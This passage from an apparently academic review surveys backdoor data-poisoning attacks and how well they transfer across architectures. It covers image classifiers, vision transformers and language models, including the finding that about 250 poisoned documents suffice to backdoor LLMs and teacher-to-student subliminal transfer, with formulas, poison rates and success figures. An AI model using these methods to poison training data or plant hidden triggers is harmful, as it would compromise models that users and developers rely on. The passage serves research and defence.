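In BadNets, Gu and colleagues first considered a hypothetical design. An attacker who could choose the architecture could run two networks side by side, one for the real task and one to detect the trigger, and add a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. But in their outsourced-training scenario, the customer specifies the architecture, so the attacker controls only the weights. They therefore asked whether one ordinary network could do both jobs.

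BadNets first tested the attack on a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. The paper tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the least successful of the 90 backdoors failed on 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, the network had to answer each triggered digit with the next one up, so it still had to read the digit correctly before giving the wrong answer. This backdoor failed on 0.56% of triggered images.

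They then backdoored a larger network that finds and classifies US road signs in photographs. It misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs, and small pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers.

The two networks detected their triggers in different places. The digit reader developed filters for the trigger in its first layer. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the road-sign network, but they found neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. Unlike in the Trojaning Attack, the attacker didn't have to pick a neuron, because each network developed its own detector during training.

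BadNets is weak evidence that one set of poisoned data works on many networks. Its two networks had different tasks and different poisoned data, and the attacker trained both. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do.

Chen and colleagues, whose attacker only adds pictures to a training set, gave up this advantage later the same year. One of their methods blends a pattern into the whole photograph:

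$$\tilde{x} = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $k$ is a pattern of the same size and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the pattern is. For $k$ they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. They also tried a pair of purple sunglasses, pasted onto the face.

These triggers were tested on two face recognisers, DeepID and VGG-Face. DeepID was trained from scratch on the poisoned data. For VGG-Face, 37 layers that others had trained on clean faces were kept, and only the last layer was retrained. The table gives the number of poisoned images and the attack success rate (ASR) for each network, with the same blending on both.

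| Trigger | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 230 images: 95.70% | 1,154 images: 92.70% |
| Random noise | 115 images: 97.43% | 11 images: 99.86% |
| Purple sunglasses | 57 images: about 90% | 230 images: 93.13% |

All three triggers worked on both networks, which supports the claim that fixed triggers are model-agnostic. However, the number of poisoned images needed was very different. VGG-Face needed about five times as many Hello Kitty images as DeepID, but only 11 noise images. DeepID might have needed fewer than 115, the smallest number that Chen and colleagues tried. An attacker who had tested only on DeepID could not have predicted either VGG-Face result.

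This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the poisoned data could change more of one network than the other. VGG-Face's other layers were frozen, so it could respond only to what those layers passed on, which was probably a clear signal from the noise and a weak one from the cartoon.

### Why such different networks learn the same trigger

As in the road-sign example, training reduces the clean loss and the poisoned loss together. If a fraction $\pi$ of the training set carries the trigger, the average loss is

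$$L(\theta) = (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \pi\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

Take a network $f$ that has learned its task and ignores the trigger. Compare it with a network $g$ that gives the same answers as $f$ on ordinary pictures and the target label on triggered ones. If no ordinary picture contains the trigger, both have the same clean loss. On the poisoned pictures, $f$ keeps giving the true class, which disagrees with the attacker's label, while $g$ makes almost no error. So

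$$L(f) - L(g) \approx \pi\,L_{\text{poison}}(f).$$

This difference is positive whatever layers the network has, as long as some setting of its weights would make it behave like $g$.

The difference can also be large when $\pi$ is small. Suppose there are ten classes and $f$ gives the true class a probability of 99%, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, the loss is 0.01 on an ordinary picture and 6.8 on a poisoned one. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, they account for about 87% of the total loss. This share grows as a network that ignores the trigger gets better at its real task.

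However, this argument proves only that better weights exist. Training might not find them, or it might reduce the loss by memorising the poisoned pictures individually, which would leave no backdoor.

One explanation for why training usually finds the trigger is that the corrections from poisoned examples reinforce each other. Each training step combines corrections from many examples. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ from one another, so their corrections partly cancel. Poisoned pictures all have the same pattern and label, so their corrections point the same way. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, write the sum of the corrections from $N$ poisoned examples as roughly $N \cdot g_{\text{trigger}}$, where $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the correction they share.

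They argue that a simple part of a network should therefore learn a trigger before a complicated part. To test this, they added a two-layer branch to the convolutional network WRN-16-1, connecting the input directly to the final classifier. Before training, the gradients at the outputs of the short branch and the main network were about equal. Within six passes through a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, the gradient for BadNets pictures was more than 20 times as large in the short branch as in the main network, while the ratio for ordinary pictures stayed close to 1.

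Zhu and colleagues gave the short branch an attention mechanism that helps it concentrate on a small region, which exaggerates the effect. But the branch still learned the BadNets backdoor when they removed the mechanism. They also note that the main network eventually learns the backdoor too if nothing prevents it. Nearly any image classifier should be able to learn a pattern that two layers can learn, which would explain why fixed triggers work on so many of them.

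Another explanation is that a trigger is an unusually strong feature of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having cat ears or containing a red square. They then imagine training many models on random parts of a dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the models' average performance on unseen examples with the feature, when exactly $k$ of their training examples had it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

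$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each extra picture of it helps the model a lot, while grass is a weak one. To estimate a trigger's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the modified dataset.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in a poisoned dataset, on the grounds that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. The paper uses this assumption to build a detector that removes the training examples with the strongest feature, and reports that it works against a range of standard attacks. This is indirect evidence that the triggers in those attacks were strong.

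They also show that a trigger doesn't have to look artificial. When they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, without changing any labels, models trained on the images became more likely to classify other things wearing hats as cats. Even in the unmodified dataset, a tennis ball works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball". A network that ignored every such pattern would also ignore many useful ones, so it is hard to avoid backdoors by choosing a different architecture.

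But this explanation doesn't imply that a trigger will work on every model. Strength is defined for a particular learning algorithm, because $g_\phi$ is the performance of models which that algorithm produced. A red square can therefore be a strong feature for one network and a weak one for another. The Hello Kitty trigger seems to have differed in strength between VGG-Face and DeepID in this way.

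Making a trigger more visible in the training data can make the attack less successful. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses this effect in regularised generalised linear models, a family of simple classifiers. The trigger has a fixed strength when the attacker uses it, like a sticker of fixed size on a road sign, but the attacker can choose its strength in the training data. As the training trigger gets stronger, the ASR rises to a peak and then falls. A stronger trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to classify, which may reduce their influence on the model.

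Chen and colleagues' 2017 results show a similar pattern for a deep network. They blended a random noise trigger into 1,154 training images and tested it at $\alpha = 0.1$. The attack success rate was 44.90% when the training images also used $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 14.17% when they used $\alpha = 0.2$. The theory doesn't cover deep networks, and the first rate may be higher simply because the trigger looked the same in training and testing.

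### The same poison on small and large transformers

Fixed triggers work very reliably on convolutional networks when a large share of the training data is poisoned. Zhu and colleagues add results for three more architectures to the three BadNets results quoted earlier. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets and the blended trigger both had an ASR above 98% on WRN-16-1, ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18.

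Early results on vision transformers favoured the attacker but varied by dataset and model. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that BadNets worked on them. In *BadRes* (2022), BadNets had an ASR similar to that of other attacks when tested on datasets of small images, but its ASR fell to about 85% on ImageNet and on Food-101, a set of food photographs. It was also less effective on two other transformers, BEiT and DeiT. The BadRes paper proposes a rival attack, so its authors had little reason to look for the best settings for BadNets.

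A clearer failure appears in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet. They started from three clean vision transformers and fine-tuned each on BadNets data. All three have the same 12 blocks of layers. They differ in width, which is how many numbers represent each patch of the picture, and in how many attention heads they have. (A head is one of the units that weigh the patches against one another.)

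| Model | Width | Attention heads | ASR with 1% poisoned | ASR with 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 192 | 3 | 0.19% | 97.89% |
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 6 | 0.15% | 98.12% |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 12 | 97.02% | 97.27% |

With a thousand classes, a random guess would hit the target 0.1% of the time, so at a poison rate of 1% the attack on the two smaller models failed completely. That rate amounts to nearly 13,000 ImageNet pictures, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed 57 to backdoor a face recogniser using sunglasses as the trigger.

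The small models could represent the trigger, because they learned it at 10%. So an architecture can meet the one condition in the loss argument and still not learn the backdoor from a given dataset.

It isn't clear why the attacks failed, and Zhu and colleagues did not investigate. They wanted a working attack to test their defence against, so they raised the poison rate to 10%. Possible causes include the models' size and the fine-tuning, since all three models started with weights that already worked well on clean pictures. A different training schedule might have changed the small models' weights more. The table gives only one ASR for each setting and doesn't cover training from scratch.

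The table does show how much a claim can depend on the budget. The last column alone would suggest that the attack is model-agnostic, at least among vision transformers, but the column before it would suggest the opposite.

### Poison that works only at certain image sizes

Poisoned data can also exploit the resizing of pictures before they reach the network. Most image networks take pictures of one fixed size, so software shrinks larger photographs first. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) exploit this step in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*. Their poisoned image looks like an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph at full size, but shrinking it produces a different picture that contains the trigger. For example, someone who checks the labels sees a photograph of person A labelled "A", while the network trains on a picture of person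 B wearing the trigger, also labelled "A".

To make the poison for this attack, an attacker only needs to know how the software resizes pictures, whereas many clean-label attacks require a model. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as model-agnostic.

The evidence comes from three convolutional networks. In a set of 4,921 photographs of 60 people, 59 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 100% on ResNet18, and 30 gave 95.4%. The same poisoned images worked as well on VGG16 as a plain, visible trigger did. The attack also succeeded on DenseNet121, but with a different dataset and different poisoned images, so that result shows only that the procedure is repeatable. The evidence that the same images can be reused across networks is limited to ResNet18 and VGG16, both of which started from weights trained on ImageNet.

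The images also work only if the victim shrinks pictures to 96, 112 or 224 pixels a side, the three sizes for which Wang and colleagues made them. This improves on earlier attacks of this kind, which could handle only one size. But their list of commonly used sizes also includes 336 for ResNet and 256 for VGG. For AlexNet, an older convolutional network, it gives only 256 and 512, so the images should fail there because of the input size, not the network's layers. To block the attack without changing the network, Wang and colleagues recommend first resizing each picture to a random intermediate size, which disrupts the hidden image.

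A paper that runs every architecture through the same image-loading code can't show whether an attack depends on that code. Plain stickers are less fragile because they are in the picture at every size, but they also depend on preprocessing. If the victim's software crops out the corner with the sticker, the trigger never reaches the network.

### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

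Researchers have also asked whether attackers need more poisoned data to backdoor larger language models. Larger models usually train on more text, so if a backdoor required a fixed share of that text, attacking the largest models would take an enormous number of poisoned documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

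Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about equally well across sizes even though this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

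Larger models train on more clean text but also learn more from each example, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text help separate them. Among models of the same size, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the backdoor. This fits the loss argument, because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counter what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones.

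Souly and colleagues checked whether the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other models. They continued the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, with a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on anything from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and again with GPT-3.5-turbo. (In Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poison comes from another model, the share did matter.)

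The way the victim batches the training data still had some effect. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, it took more of them to backdoor Pythia. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, however much poison each step contains. An attacker who only supplies documents doesn't control how the victim groups them into batches.

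These results show that the attack is largely independent of model size, but not that it is independent of architecture, because all 72 models were dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. The later experiments used other models and different backdoors, but they tested how much poison each model needed, not whether one poisoned dataset works on different architectures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model was also much smaller than today's leading mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. It adds that producing gibberish is a far simpler behaviour than, say, stealing data.

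Other work from 2026 suggests that larger models are easier to attack with some backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger makes the model output a fixed string of text. The ASR rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, in every configuration tested. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses a method that trains a small set of weights added to the model Qwen 2.5. The version with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than the one with 1.5 billion, although many of the settings had only one to three runs. Among the vision transformers, too, only the largest learned the trigger at a poison rate of 1%. Perhaps gibberish is so easy to learn that even the smallest of Souly and colleagues' models needed no more poisoned examples than the larger ones.

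The poisoned share may still determine how much a model's ordinary performance suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this without measuring any backdoor. They trained language models on text with a share $\varepsilon$ corrupted and measured the relative increase $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

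Seddik and Seddik's simplified learner suggests that $a = 2$. Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ is usually 2 when the training loss depends smoothly enough on $\varepsilon$. In their training runs, though, $a$ was not a whole number, and both $a$ and $C$ increased with model size, so the square law may not hold for real language models. The shares they tested were larger than those in backdoor attacks, so the size of the effect at 0.00016% is uncertain.

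A backdoor also has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the ASR slowly fell, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) included that stage, but its poison had no trigger and made models prefer certain answers all the time. About 40% of the effect survived in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. If backdoors behave the same way, larger models could be easier to poison at first but lose more of the effect before anyone uses them.

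## Poisoned data made with another model

A fixed trigger works on many architectures partly because the attacker also changes the labels. An attacker who has to leave every label correct and wants no visible trigger in the training images usually has to compute the poison on some network. The victim may well train a different network, so architecture matters again.

### Why correct labels usually require a model

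Training does little to make a network learn the trigger when the poisoned pictures have correct labels. If the labels are wrong, a network that ignores the trigger has a large loss on every poisoned picture. But if the attacker puts the yellow square on genuine speed limit signs and labels them "speed limit", the network can classify them from the sign alone. Its loss on these pictures is already small, so learning the square would barely reduce it.

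One way to make a network learn the trigger is to make the poisoned pictures hard to recognise. Souri and colleagues describe a 2019 attack that does this with adversarial examples. The attacker alters a picture until a network has trouble classifying it, then adds the trigger, which is easier to learn than the picture's content. But the trigger is visible in the poisoned pictures, and the attack fails if the trigger is too faint to notice.

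Other attackers leave the trigger out of the training data. They slightly alter correctly labelled pictures so that a network trained on them will later respond to the trigger. To choose the alterations, the attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects a network, and that calculation requires an actual network.

Early attacks of this kind matched a network's internal features. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) explains the weakness of this approach for a related attack, which has no trigger and aims to make a network misclassify one particular picture, $x_t$. Let $h(x)$ be the features of picture $x$, meaning the numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces for it. The attacker alters a correctly labelled picture $x$ until $h(x)$ nearly equals $h(x_t)$. If the victim trains a new last layer on these features, the network will probably give both pictures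 the same label. But if the victim's network computes different features, the two pictures' features may no longer be close, and the attack fails.

Their remedy was to use several stand-in models, with feature functions $h_1, \dots, h_m$, and several poisoned pictures $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| h_i(x_t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i(\tilde{x}_j) \right\|^2}{\left\| h_i(x_t) \right\|^2},$$

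which puts the target at the centre of the poisoned pictures in every stand-in's features at once. A linear classifier that gives all the poisoned pictures one label must give the same label to everything between them. An earlier method only required the target to be somewhere among them, and it usually ended up near the edge, where a small difference between networks could push it outside. Moving it to the centre raised the success rate by 26.75% on average when victims fine-tuned the whole network.

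A few clean-label attacks, including the image-resizing attack and *Checkerboard* (2026), need no model. *Checkerboard* derives its trigger from a formula, without any training data. It worked on four convolutional networks and two transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with an ASR as high as 98.83% on DenseNet-121. The transformers needed more poisoned images, or a stronger trigger at test time, to reach similar rates. Architectures that learned the ordinary task better also tended to learn the backdoor better. This complicates comparisons between architectures, because a low ASR on a transformer may only mean that the model learned the ordinary task poorly in that experiment.

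### Sleeper Agent

In 2021, Souri and colleagues published the first attack with a hidden trigger that worked on networks trained from scratch. The attacker chooses a trigger $p$ (a small colourful patch), a source class such as dogs, and a target class such as cats. The goal is to make the network classify pictures of dogs with the patch as cats. To do this, the attacker alters some of the cat pictures in the training set, without adding the patch or changing their labels. In the main experiments, Souri and colleagues altered 1% of the training set and changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

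If $\delta_i$ is the alteration to picture $i$ and $y_t$ is the target label, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{source}} \left[ L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x + p),\, y_t\big) \right]
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The condition on the right describes the victim's training, which turns the altered pictures into weights $\theta(\delta)$. The expression on the left measures how well the trigger works on the resulting network, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another. Solving this directly would take far too much computation for a deep network, because the attacker would have to train a network to completion to test each set of alterations, and trace the effect of every pixel through every training step to improve them.

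Gradient matching avoids it by looking at one training step at a time. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on patched dogs with the label "cat", and $L_{\text{train}}$ the loss on the altered cats with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the alterations to minimise

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\| \, \|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

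The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. A training step of size $\eta$ on the altered cats moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$, and this changes the attacker's loss by approximately

$$-\eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}.$$

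If the gradients are aligned, the change is negative. Each training step on cats then also makes the victim's network more likely to classify a patched dog as a cat, even though its training data contains no patched dogs.

The formula also shows why the poison may not work on another architecture. Both gradients have one entry for each weight of the stand-in model. A different architecture has different weights, usually a different number of them, and the calculation doesn't use them. The attack therefore depends on the victim's network also learning whatever the altered pixels exploit in the stand-in.

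Even when the attacker's stand-in model has the same architecture as the victim's network, their weights differ. The stand-in starts out trained on clean data, while the victim's network trains on poisoned data and its weights change throughout training. Souri and colleagues therefore periodically retrained the stand-in on the current version of the poisoned data. They also altered the images with the largest gradients, which have the most influence on training. On ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 33.95% with neither measure, 59.42% with retraining alone, 63.49% with selection alone and 85.27% with both. Four rounds of retraining were enough, since eight raised the rate only to 86.48%.

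Using a group of stand-in models addresses the same problem, because the alterations then have to work on several sets of weights. With ResNet-18s and no retraining, the attack success rate was 63.49% for one network, 64.70% for two and 74.81% for four. With retraining, it was 85.27% for one network and 88.45% for four, a small difference given standard errors of about six points. Retraining and larger groups seem to have partly the same effect, which is to keep the poison from fitting one set of weights too closely.

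These rates are for one source class and one target class at a time. On the same task, two older clean-label attacks averaged 4.09% and 3.66% across three architectures, which is consistent with an earlier benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

### Crafting on one architecture and attacking another

Souri and colleagues' black-box tests used the same dataset and poison rate as their grey-box tests. The table gives the ASR on each victim model. Its means are recalculated from these results because three of the averages printed in the paper do not match them.

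| Stand-in models | Retraining | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network of the victim's own architecture | yes | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% | 77.78% |
| One ResNet-18 | yes | not tested | 29.10% | 31.96% | 30.53% |
| Four networks: MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 | no | 70.30% | not tested | 46.48% | 58.39% |
| Four networks: the two architectures other than the victim's | no | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% | 53.60% |
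| Six networks: all three architectures | no | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% | 73.70% |

Poison from a single ResNet-18 lost more than half its effect when the victim trained a different convolutional network. Its retention was 0.40 on MobileNetV2 (29.10/72.92) and 0.43 on VGG11 (31.96/75.15). The second decimal place means little because the researchers drew pairs of classes at random, and some pairs are much easier to attack than others. In their comparison with the older attacks, poison crafted on the victim's own architecture had rates of 75.96% on MobileNetV2 and 86.60% on VGG11, which would put both retentions just under 0.40.

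Retention also depends on which architecture is used to craft the poison and which one the victim trains. When Souri and colleagues crafted poison on VGG11 and the victim trained ResNet-18, the ASR was 57.47%, a retention of 0.67. With the architectures swapped, retention was 0.43. A single retention figure therefore applies to a pair of architectures in a particular order, not to the attack in general.

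Mixed groups of stand-ins clearly helped. On MobileNetV2 and VGG11, the mean rate rose from 30.53% with a single ResNet-18 stand-in to 48.84% with a mixed group. The group's overall mean of 53.60% isn't comparable with the 30.53% because it also includes ResNet-18, the easiest of the three victims for that group. The single stand-in also used retraining, which the groups did not, so groups with retraining might do better still.

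It also helps if the group includes an architecture closely related to the victim's. The group containing ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18, reached 70.30% on ResNet-18, compared with 63.11% for the group of MobileNetV2s and VGG11s.

Adding the victim's own architecture raised the rate by 5 points on ResNet-18, 25 on MobileNetV2 and 30 on VGG11. But those groups also had six members instead of four, which may account for some of the gain. In the earlier test, going from two ResNet-18s to four added 10 points. The gains on MobileNetV2 and VGG11 are much bigger than that, which suggests that they came mostly from the matching architecture. On ResNet-18, group size could explain the whole difference.

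The six-network group is probably the most useful result in the table for an attacker. Souri and colleagues stress that a single group can produce poison that works on a range of architectures, and the six-network group's mean of 73.70% is close to the 77.78% for poison tailored to each victim. An attacker who can list the likely architectures may not need to know which one the victim will pick. The victim-excluded row is the relevant one for architectures missing from that list.

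All of these networks are convolutional, and all the transfer tests use CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the main experiments tested the attack only on the architecture used to craft the poison. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2.

Attackers can also change how the stand-in trains. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* does this for models that process computer programs. It describes a trade-off in earlier attacks: fixed triggers carry over well but are easy to spot, while computed triggers are harder to spot but carry over less well. Its own stand-in trains on

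$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|u\| \le \rho} \; L(\theta + u),$$

where $u$ is a small shift in the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The loss then has to stay low across a whole neighbourhood of weights, and the hope is that triggers computed on such a model depend less on its exact weights. When the victim trained on a different dataset, the average ASR was 80.1%, which was 12.4% better than the best earlier attack with computed triggers. The paper's main evidence concerns a change of dataset, though, and it used only two code models, so it says much less about a change of architecture.

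### When the attacker uses the stand-in only to make a choice

Some attackers use a stand-in model to plan the attack but not to generate any pixels in the poisoned images. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) examines backdoors in which one trigger leads to several wrong answers. The trigger might make a model label cats and dogs as trucks, and ships as birds. Such backdoors are harder for a model to learn than those with a single target, and the researchers suspected that earlier attackers had paired the original and target classes badly.

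The attacker averages a stand-in model's features over each class, groups classes with similar averages, and gives each group a target class whose features are far from the group's. The attacker then uses ordinary fixed-trigger poisoning, adding a small white square to images and changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, with five target classes and a poison rate of 0.2%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 73.0% when the stand-in and the victim were both ResNet-18. It was 72.9% with VGG16 as the stand-in and 71.6% with MobileNetV2. Across all the poison rates and training methods tested, changing the stand-in changed the ASR by at most 3.28 percentage points.

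The pairing mattered much more than which stand-in was used to choose it. A random pairing at the same poison rate gave only 50.7%, so changing the stand-in preserved nearly all of a 22-point gain. This is much better than Sleeper Agent's transfer, probably because the attacker takes only a list of class pairs from the stand-in, and any competent network will represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks. The victim was always ResNet-18 and every stand-in was convolutional, so the result doesn't show whether the attack transfers as well with transformers.

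A similar pattern appears with text. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker uses a stand-in model to choose which correctly labelled texts to poison. Texts chosen with any of three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) worked well against all three. Texts chosen with an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time, generally gave a lower ASR on the transformers, most noticeably for film reviews. An attack can therefore transfer less well between very different architectures even when the stand-in only selects the texts.

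### Are transformers harder to poison?

Recent image attacks have tested poison from convolutional networks on vision transformers, with results that seem to contradict one another.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, built a backdoor with a separate faint trigger for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, so the attacker can choose any class as the model's output. They computed the triggers on a public ResNet-18 as a stand-in for the victim's model, then added them to a few pictures per class and changed the labels, so the attack isn't clean-label. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for victim models with three architectures.

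| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 79.35% | 5.10% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 90.66% | 57.72% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 93.75% | 75.37% |

The attack on the transformer appears to have transferred moderately well at the highest poison rate, but it almost completely failed at the lowest. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the different features that the two kinds of network learn.

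That may be right, but the table can't confirm it, because calculating retention on the transformer requires its ASR with triggers computed on a transformer, which the table does not include. Dividing by the ResNet-18 rate instead would be misleading. For ResNet-50, that would give a "retention" of 1.10 at the lowest poison rate. The transformer may have needed more poison, whichever model was used to make it. Its clean accuracy was only about 61%, compared with about 70% for ResNet-18 and 75% for ResNet-50, which fits the pattern in *Checkerboard*. Two small vision transformers had also failed to learn even a plain BadNets trigger at a poison rate of 1%, with no stand-in involved.

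By contrast, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, found that a vision transformer was the most vulnerable network they tested. Their attack exploits machine unlearning, in which a model's owner removes the influence of certain training examples, for instance because a privacy law requires it. The backdoor is weak when training ends and becomes much stronger once the owner unlearns some clean examples. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from under 40% to 92.7%. They computed the trigger on ResNet-18 and also tried it on ResNet-50, VGG11, another convolutional network called AllCNN and the transformer.

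They suggest that transformers are vulnerable because they make fewer built-in assumptions about images and can memorise more complicated associations. But in another of their experiments, the stand-in contributed little to the attack's strength. When they replaced the computed trigger with random noise, the ASR on CIFAR-10 after unlearning was still 85.8%. Across four datasets, the computed trigger was 1.5 to 13.4 points better than noise, and its main advantage was being much harder to see. If random noise works nearly as well, success on a new architecture is mostly evidence that fixed triggers carry over, and provides little evidence about poison that depends on a stand-in.

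*IU* and the unlearning study differ in dataset, number of triggers and what the victim does after training, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Neither isolates the effect of moving computed poison from a convolutional network to a transformer.

*The Eminence in Shadow* comes closer. Its attack, Eminence, blends a pattern $k$ into each picture by the same formula as the Hello Kitty attack, but the attacker computes $k$ on a stand-in. If $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are two different pictures with the pattern added, the attacker looks for the $k$ that minimises

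$$\mathbb{E}_{i \ne j} \, \big\| h(\tilde{x}_i) - h(\tilde{x}_j) \big\|,$$

subject to a limit on the pattern's strength. This pulls the features of all triggered pictures together, whatever the pictures show. The paper argues that they end up in the sparsely populated region between classes, where a handful of poisoned examples can decide the label for the whole cluster. The experiments used a poison rate of 0.01%, which on CIFAR-10 is five pictures.

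The paper reports high success rates on three transformers, ViT, SimpleViT and CCT, but only some of those results involve reuse. In the rows labelled "white-box", the attacker optimised the trigger on the victim's own architecture. Those rates, from 93.8% to 100%, show that the procedure is repeatable. In the "grey-box" and "black-box" rows, the trigger came from ResNet-34, and the rates were between 87.4% and 99.8%. (The paper's terms are not the usual ones. Its grey-box attacker knows the kind of data but not the exact architecture.)

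The table gives results for both transferred triggers and triggers optimised on the target model, so retention can be calculated properly. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, a trigger optimised on ResNet-34 reached 91.2% on ViT in the grey-box setting, while one optimised on ViT reached 97.3%, giving a retention of 0.94. Across all three transformers, three datasets and both kinds of labelling, grey-box retention ranged from 0.90 to almost 1.00. For Sleeper Agent, retention between two convolutional networks was about 0.40.

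This is the best evidence so far that a computed trigger can carry over from a convolutional network to transformers, but it has two gaps. First, the paper states where the trigger came from but doesn't say whether the same poisoned pictures were used on every victim. The attacker may have reused the trigger to make new ones, in which case the result wouldn't show that a single released dataset can backdoor them all. Second, a trigger that pulls features together might disturb even an unpoisoned network, as universal adversarial perturbations do. Testing the same trigger on a clean copy of each transformer would show how much of the ASR comes from the five poisoned pictures.

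### Hidden signals from one language model to another

Language models are often trained on text written by other models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on unrelated material the teacher produced. They called this subliminal learning. For example, a student trained on number sequences written by a teacher that likes owls comes to like owls too. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student can acquire a teacher's backdoor in the same way.

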